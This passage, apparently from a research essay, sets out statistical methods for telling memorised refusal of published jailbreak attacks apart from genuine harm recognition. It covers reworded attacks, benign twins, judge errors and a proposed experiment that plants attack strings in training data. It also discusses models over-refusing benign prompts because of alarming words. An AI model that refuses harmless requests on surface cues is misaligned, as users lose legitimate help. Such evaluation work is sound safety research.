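| Unpublished | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

The unpublished attacks show how much rewording lowers refusals when the model has never trained on the original. Subtracting that drop from the drop for published attacks gives the string effect:

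(95 − 70) − (72 − 66) = 19 points.

The 23-point difference between published and unpublished originals would be a poorer estimate, because it includes any difference in difficulty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a single rate p from n independent prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n). For four independent cells of the same size, the variances add:

standard error = √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.66 × 0.34) / n] = √(0.6835 / n).

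With 200 prompts per cell, the standard error is 5.8 points, so the 95 percent interval for the string effect is about ±11.5 points, or 7.5 to 30.5. With 50 prompts per cell, the interval is about ±23 points and includes zero. The four rates would look the same in a table, but they could easily have come from a model with no string effect.

At these refusal rates, an evaluator who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect needs about 150 prompts per cell to detect an effect of 19 percentage points, 540 for 10 points and 2,140 for 5 points. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for model evaluations, calculates how many items are needed for the simpler case of comparing two rates.

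### What the 19 points assume

The most important assumption is that, without exposure, rewording would have lowered refusals by the same amount for both kinds of attack. The same person or program should therefore reword both sets, with the set labels hidden. The two sets should also come from the same attack families and have similar payloads.

Selection can break this assumption even when the sets look alike. People publish attacks partly because their exact wording works, so rewording may weaken a published attack more than an unpublished one. A weaker attack draws more refusals, which would hide part of the string effect. The problem is worst for attacks optimised by a search program, since changing a few characters can disable them. Publishing a random half of a newly written set, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

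The unpublished attacks must also be absent from every stage of training, including filters. If training on the published set also improves refusal of the unpublished originals, the drop for unpublished attacks is no longer a clean baseline. Training on rewordings of the published attacks can hide memorisation, as it did in Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis.

Some published attacks may never have reached the training data. In the example, the expected refusal rate for the published originals without exposure is 76 percent, which is the 70 percent for reworded attacks plus 6 points. If the exposed attacks were otherwise typical, exposure could have raised their refusal rate by at most 24 points, to 100 percent. An average effect of 19 points across all the published attacks would then require at least 19/24, or 79 percent, of them to have been in the training data.

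Judge errors can shrink the measured effect or create a false one. In Chang and colleagues' audit, WildGuard misclassified as compliant about 37 percent of the replies that people had not labelled compliant, and it missed about 2 percent of the compliant ones. If those error rates applied in every cell, a true string effect of 19 points would appear as about 12. The measured rates would also move towards 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest. With 200 prompts per cell, the interval would widen to about ±14 points, too wide for the evaluator to detect the effect.

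An error confined to one cell is worse. Suppose the model refuses 85 percent of the published originals, and in another 10 percent opens with a stock refusal before helping. A judge misled by the opening would report 95 percent. The measured string effect would then be 19 points, of which 9 would be real and 10 would come from the judge's error. People should therefore check a sample of replies from each cell, including replies the judge scored as safe.

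The interval also describes only one model. It accounts for variation in the choice of prompts, but a model from another training run on the same data might respond differently to the same attacks. To make a claim about a training method, an evaluator needs to test several models trained with it.

### Ceilings, pairs and clusters

A refusal rate can't rise above 100 percent, which compresses differences near the top of the scale. Suppose rewording lowered the refusal rate for published attacks from 99 to 95 percent, and again lowered the rate for unpublished ones from 72 to 66. The string effect would be 4 − 6, or −2 points, which suggests no memorisation.

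Comparing odds gives the opposite impression. The odds of refusal fall by a factor of 5.2 for the published attacks, from 99 to 1 down to 19 to 1, but only by a factor of 1.3 for the unpublished attacks. Neither scale is right in every case, because nobody knows how rewording would have affected the published attacks if the model had not been exposed to them. The choice of scale hardly matters in the main example, where calculating from the odds gives 19.4 points instead of 19.

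It is safer to avoid the ceiling by choosing attacks that succeed fairly often on other models. Choosing them by their success on the tested model would bring back the selection problem. An evaluator can also collect several replies to each prompt to distinguish prompts that a model always refuses from those it usually refuses.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. In practice the reworded prompts are usually versions of the originals, so each attack supplies its own comparison. Let b be the share of attacks that the model refuses only in the original wording, and c the share that it refuses only when reworded. The drop is b − c, and its variance is

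[b + c − (b − c)²] / n.

Suppose b and c are 27 and 2 percent for published attacks, and 14 and 8 percent for unpublished ones. The drops are still 25 and 6 points, but with 200 attacks of each kind, pairing narrows the interval for the string effect from ±11.5 to about ±9.2 points. This is because some requests are easier to refuse than others in any wording, and pairing cancels out that variation. Pairing doesn't correct for a rewording that makes one set of attacks weaker.

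Treating related prompts as independent can make the interval too narrow. Suppose each cell's 200 prompts come from 20 templates, ten from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as large as for independent prompts. The interval grows from ±11.5 to about ±19 points, which is roughly the size of the effect. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

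Several rewordings of one attack form a cluster too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single prompts. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60 percent too small.

Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces the noise from randomness in the replies, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, averaging four replies per prompt halves the variance of the overall score, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to save effort, since that can change the behaviour under test. It also may not remove the noise. Zhang and colleagues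 used settings that should have produced the same reply every time, yet 1.0 to 4.3 percent of refusal verdicts changed when they repeated a run.

### When the string effect is zero

A string effect of zero is evidence against memorised wording, but it does not show that a model recognises harm. The next table gives invented rates for three cases in which the string effect is zero.

| Habit and rewording | Published: original | Published: reworded | Unpublished: original | Unpublished: reworded | Benign twins of the originals |
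|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses alarming words, which the rewording keeps | 96% | 94% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Refuses alarming words, which the rewording removes | 96% | 30% | 95% | 29% | 90% |
| Recognises the harm | 96% | 94% | 95% | 93% | 6% |

A model that reacts to alarming words treats published and unpublished attacks alike, because both contain such words. The four rates for harmful prompts are the same in the first and last rows, so adding more harmful prompts would not distinguish the two behaviours, but the benign twins do.

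A complete design therefore has eight cells, with a benign twin for each harmful prompt. The twin must keep the template and as many of the alarming words as possible while removing the harmful aim. The evaluator can then calculate the harm gap in every cell. If the string effect is large for harmful prompts and similar for their benign twins, the model has probably learned to refuse the published template regardless of what it contains.

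### Planting attack strings on purpose

With the four-cell design, researchers have to guess what a model would have done without the published attacks. They could observe this directly by training two models that differ only in whether they have seen chosen attack strings, much as Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes in forecasting models. The numbers in the proposal below are only illustrative.

Researchers would write 400 new attacks from several families and set other families aside for testing. They would then give two copies of one open base model the same safety training, but add 200 of the attacks, chosen at random and each followed by a refusal, to one copy's data. The other copy's data would include 200 extra refusals of plain requests on unrelated topics, so that both copies would be trained on the same number of refusals.

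If the twins share a base model, a difference between them on the planted strings is unlikely to come from chance variation in training. Chang and colleagues found that models from one pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts after separate safety training. The researchers should still repeat the experiment with several training orders and at least one other base model. They could also vary the number of copies of each string to see how many memorisation requires.

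Both twins would then respond to the planted strings, rewordings of them, the 200 unplanted attacks, attacks from new families, and benign counterparts of each kind. The table gives the main possible outcomes.

| Where the exposed twin refuses more often | What that would show |
|---|---|
| Only on the exact planted strings | Memorised refusal |
| On the planted strings and their rewordings, but not on other attacks | Learning tied to those particular requests, beyond their exact wording |
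| On unplanted attacks with the same templates, and on their benign twins | Cue-based refusal of the template |
| On unplanted attacks from the same families, but not on benign twins | Refusal that generalises within a family |
| On new families as well, but not on benign twins | Refusal that generalises between families |
| On nearly all prompts, including ordinary harmless ones | A greater readiness to refuse |
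| Nowhere | No detectable effect of exposure |

The results could combine several of these. For example, the exposed twin might refuse planted strings 30 points more often and unplanted attacks from the same families 10 points more often, with no change on benign twins. About 20 of the 30 points would then be specific to the planted strings, and 10 would have carried over to the unplanted attacks.

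If the exposed twin shows no improvement anywhere, the reason might be that both twins already refuse almost every attack. To leave room for improvement, the researchers should choose attacks that often succeed after the ordinary safety training. They should also measure whether the exposed twin assigns a higher probability to the planted refusals than the other twin does. If it does not, the training was too weak to test anything. If it does, the model has learned the text without a measurable change in its behaviour, and the confidence interval shows how large an effect the test could have missed.

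The exposed twin might refuse the planted strings less often than the other twin. That would be surprising when the researchers paired each string with a refusal, but more plausible if they planted the attacks as ordinary web text with no reply. A third twin trained on such text would test whether training on descriptions of an attack weakens refusal, as Libert and Henselmans suspected for the insider-trading scenario.

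The same experiment could check the four-cell design. The researchers would treat the planted attacks as "published" and the others as "unpublished", calculate the string effect for the exposed twin alone, and compare it with the true difference between the twins. In the example with 30 and 10 points, the four-cell estimate should be at most about 20, because exposure also raised refusals of the unplanted attacks. The estimate would be lower if exposure had raised refusals more for rewordings of planted attacks than for rewordings of unplanted ones.
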